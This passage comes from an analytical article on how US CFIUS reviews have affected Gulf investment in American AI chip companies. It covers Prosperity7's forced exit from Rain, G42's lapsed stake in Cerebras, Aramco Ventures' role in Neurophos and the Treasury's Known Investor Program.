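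Confidentiality is partly meant to protect the companies, as the Congressional Research Service notes. They give CFIUS details of their owners, technology and plans, and would be less willing to report deals voluntarily if rivals could read about them. A startup might also lose customers if the government announced that its lead investor was a security risk. Confidentiality also protects intelligence, because CFIUS uses classified reporting to find unreported deals, and fully explaining a decision could reveal what American agencies know about an investor and how they found out.

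These are good reasons to keep evidence secret, but weaker reasons to give the public no explanation. When an investor complies before the President has to decide, CFIUS could publish a short account of why the deal failed without naming the investor, although readers might guess the name in a field with few Saudi investors. The Treasury has instead been working on a "Known Investor Program" to speed up reviews for large repeat investors. That would address the complaint about delay, but it would not tell investors why CFIUS rejects a deal.

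## Later Gulf investments in American AI chip companies

When the sale became public in November 2023, Bloomberg wrote that it could have "broader implications" for Saudi Arabia's growing investments in American technology. Gulf investors have still been able to invest in American AI chip companies since then. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 has acquired new shares in the chip maker Cerebras, though they carry no votes. Aramco Ventures, which owns Prosperity7, has invested in the chip startup Neurophos, but another investor led that round, whereas Prosperity7 had been the lead investor at Rain.

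### Altman's search for Gulf money

In the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, Sam Altman was travelling in the Middle East to raise money for Tigris, his planned chip company, so he had an interest in how the United States would treat Gulf investment. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023) describes a plan to build chips like tensor processing units, which handle large volumes of specialised AI work. The chips were meant to compete with Nvidia's and make services such as ChatGPT cheaper to run.

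Altman had talked to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and the Japanese investor SoftBank about Tigris, a chip company that did not yet exist, and about a separate consumer device. He wanted tens of billions of dollars for the two ventures. The talks were at an early stage.

A state fund that puts billions into a new company usually wants a board seat or a close view of its plans, and in an American chip company such rights would give CFIUS jurisdiction over the investment. The Rain case was therefore a warning for Tigris. Altman may already have known about it, because he was a Rain shareholder and CFIUS had probably given its instruction to sell months before his trip. If he did, he evidently did not think it ruled out Gulf money for chips.

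Tigris is a poor test of the order's effect, however. Altman had other possible backers, including Microsoft and several venture firms, and Fortune noted that chips of this kind take a long time to develop. If the Gulf funds held back, they had commercial as well as legal reasons.

### G42's planned stake in Cerebras

Cerebras is a better test because its securities filings describe a CFIUS case in unusual detail. The Californian company, founded in 2016, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026) gives the processor's size as 58 times that of Nvidia's B200.

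G42 first invested in Cerebras in 2021, when an affiliate paid $40 million for 1% of the company, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). It became far more important as a customer, and Cerebras reported in its 2024 prospectus that G42 had supplied 83% of its 2023 revenue.

In May 2024 G42 agreed to buy about 22.9 million more Cerebras shares for $335 million, subject to regulatory approval. These would have made up roughly 14% of the company's issued shares at the end of that year. G42 also received an option to buy further shares at a 17.5% discount if it ordered between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services. Even the lower figure was more than six times Cerebras's total revenue in 2023. The deal would have made G42, Cerebras's dominant customer, one of its larger owners and given it a financial reason to buy more chips and shares.

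G42 and Cerebras reported G42's share purchase to CFIUS in a voluntary notice in July 2024. G42 had not yet paid for the new shares, so CFIUS could delay the purchase without forcing anyone to sell. Prosperity7 and Rain probably closed their deal without clearance.

### The review and the delayed share listing

China was again the main worry. G42 once had close ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reports that G42 had to cut those ties and sign a national security agreement with the United States to win clearance for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Members of Congress had also raised G42's Chinese connections, and NBC Miami quotes one of them, Mike Gallagher, welcoming its reduced investment in Chinese companies.

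In September 2024 Cerebras and G42 changed the deal so that the new shares would carry no votes. Cerebras then argued that the purchase no longer needed a CFIUS review. This was reasonable if G42 would have no other special rights in the company. CFIUS nevertheless kept the case open for another six months.

The case lasted about eight months, well over the usual 90-day limit, but that period starts only when CFIUS accepts a notice, and the parties can restart it by withdrawing and refiling. Cerebras has not said which of these lengthened the process.

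In September 2024, Cerebras filed to list its shares on the stock market. In March 2025, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a CFIUS review of an Abu Dhabi stake in the company was holding up the listing (*Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake*, 2025). The review ended within days of that story, but the listing did not follow. Cerebras raised $1.1 billion privately instead, and on 3 October 2025 it withdrew its plan for a listing of about $800 million (Renaissance Capital, *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO*, 2025). The CFIUS review can explain the delay up to March 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for the year that followed.

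### How the case ended

On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. According to its 2026 prospectus, CFIUS had allowed the parties to withdraw their notice on 27 March, after they had agreed in principle to change the deal again. This was more limited than the official approval described in Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

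Under the new terms, G42 would leave the share purchase agreement it had signed alongside other investors. If it still wanted the shares, it would buy non-voting stock under a separate contract. The companies also agreed to remove the price and volume commitments from their 2024 supply agreement. This last change suggests that CFIUS was concerned about G42's influence as a customer as well as its voting rights. A customer that provides most of a company's revenue can influence it through orders and prices, and the original deal tied G42's orders to cheaper shares.

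G42 never bought the $335 million of shares. CFIUS accepted a promise to restructure the deal and let the parties withdraw their notice, but the purchase deadline passed 19 days later, on 15 April 2025. The companies later cancelled the discount option and the whole supply agreement. It is therefore misleading to say that CFIUS cleared G42's investment.

Price does not seem to explain why G42 let the share purchase lapse. The contract fixed the price at $14.66 a share, and Cerebras valued the shares at $30.56 at the end of 2024, so G42 gave up a paper gain of about $363 million. The same shares would have been worth $4.2 billion at the eventual listing price. Cerebras gives no reason in its account of the lapse. G42 may have disliked the new terms, run out of time to agree a new contract, or decided that its ownership was causing too many problems for its supplier.

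In December 2025 Semafor reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor. But Cerebras issued G42 a warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price) that month and another in April 2026.

| G42's shares in Cerebras | Number | Price | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 purchase | About 1% of the company | $40 million | Not public | Not listed as an investor by December 2025 |
| May 2024 agreement | 22.9 million | $335 million | Removed in September 2024 | Lapsed in April 2025 |
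| December 2025 warrant | 1.86 million | $0.01 each | None | Exercised in January 2026 |
| April 2026 warrant | 1.66 million | $0.01 each | None | Exercised in April 2026 |

G42 paid about $35,000 for the shares from the two warrants. The shares made up roughly 1.6% of Cerebras and were worth around $650 million at the listing price. The first warrant was in effect a discount for a large customer, and Cerebras is deducting its value from revenue as related sales occur. OpenAI, an American company, received a warrant for the same class of non-voting shares, so the lack of voting rights was not necessarily a concession to CFIUS.

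### Gulf customers and Gulf owners

Cerebras remained dependent on Abu Dhabi for sales even as G42's ownership shrank. G42 accounted for 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024. Its share fell to 24% in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, accounted for another 62%, bringing their combined share to 86%. Cerebras treats the two customers as related parties.

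These purchases fall under export controls, not CFIUS. In 2024 Cerebras billed nearly all its sales, including most of those to G42, to addresses in the United States. In 2025 it billed $322 million, about 63% of its revenue, to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A machine is not necessarily located at its billing address, but the shift makes export licences more important to Cerebras.

Purchases can also finance a chip company. G42 and the university paid Cerebras large sums in advance, which helped cover its early production. Rain had no product to sell, so it could not have replaced Prosperity7's money this way. For a startup at that stage, a restriction on foreign shareholders cuts off capital that a more mature company can get from the same country through advance orders.

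Since the review, Cerebras has raised $5.6 billion in its IPO, seven times the amount planned in 2024. Its shares began trading on 14 May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO*, 2026). OpenAI, whose $51 million letter to Rain was non-binding, has a binding contract to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras and has lent it $1 billion.

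Cerebras's revenue rose 55% from a year earlier to $210.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Hardware sales fell, while revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled. The company still made a loss but raised its forecast for the year. Its shares rose 17% on growing revenue and a deal with Microsoft, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*.

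Cerebras succeeded despite a difficult CFIUS case. It could wait because it had products, customers and American investors willing to put in large sums. Its success does not show that a company as fragile as Rain could have survived a similar delay.

### Aramco's investment in Neurophos

Neurophos is closer to Rain in age and technology, and its investor, like Rain's, is part of the Saudi Aramco group. The American startup designs photonic chips, which calculate with light. If a beam's brightness represents an input and a tiny component lets 30% of the light through, the emerging light represents the input multiplied by 0.3. A detector can then add up the light from many beams. Rain's first design did the same calculations with voltages and memristors, also to save energy.

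In January 2026 Neurophos raised $110 million in a round led by Gates Frontier, Bill Gates's investment firm, and joined by Aramco Ventures. Officials worried about a Saudi state company learning how a new kind of AI chip works would have had much the same reason to object here as at Rain, so the investment is good evidence against a general ban on such investments.

The difference in role may matter because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms of a round, while smaller participants may receive little more than shares and routine financial reports. If that is all Aramco Ventures received, its stake may be outside CFIUS's authority and too small to trigger the filing rule for government-backed investors. But neither its rights nor the size of its stake is public, so this explanation is a guess.

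There is no public record of a CFIUS review of the Neurophos round. The parties may not have needed to file, or CFIUS may have cleared the investment confidentially. It is also too early to conclude that the Neurophos stake is safe, because CFIUS told Prosperity7 to sell its stake in Rain roughly 10 to 22 months after the Rain investment was announced. The same interval after the Neurophos round runs from November 2026 to November 2027.

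### A faster route for some investors

American policy changed between the two Aramco investments. In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that promised a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries. It also called for tighter limits on Chinese investment in strategic sectors. CP24 described these limits as bad news for G42 because of its history with Huawei.

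The policy offers foreign investors easier access to American companies as they distance themselves from China, and those on the fast track are expected to avoid partnerships with foreign adversaries. It also favours specific mitigation steps that a company can complete over agreements that officials must supervise indefinitely. The Cerebras case ended five weeks later with changes of roughly this kind, but the companies had made the most obvious one, removing voting rights, while Biden was still President.

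The Treasury is implementing the fast track through the Known Investor Program. An investor gives CFIUS information about its ownership, finances and foreign ties before it has a deal to report, so that officials do not have to start from scratch on each deal. The Treasury has tested the approach in a pilot, and the full program is due to start in early 2027.

If Prosperity7 had already disclosed its Chinese investments through such a program, CFIUS could have assessed the Rain deal quickly and raised any objection before the money changed hands. Rain could then have looked for another lead investor in early 2022, instead of losing one after the deal had closed. This would have required the parties to file with CFIUS before closing, which Prosperity7 and Rain may not have done.

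The program would probably not have changed the decision. It speeds up reviews without lowering the security standard, and it sets conditions on investors' ties to adversaries, which were most likely what troubled CFIUS about Prosperity7. To qualify, Aramco might have had to give up Chinese business worth far more than a share of a $25 million funding round.

Prosperity7 would also have been an unlikely candidate, because the program is meant for large repeat investors. Mubadala and PIF, which make large American investments, have more to gain from it. An investor taking a small stake in a chip startup may find it simpler to accept fewer rights from the start. Cerebras and G42 tried limiting G42's rights only after they had filed, when CFIUS was already examining the rest of their relationship.
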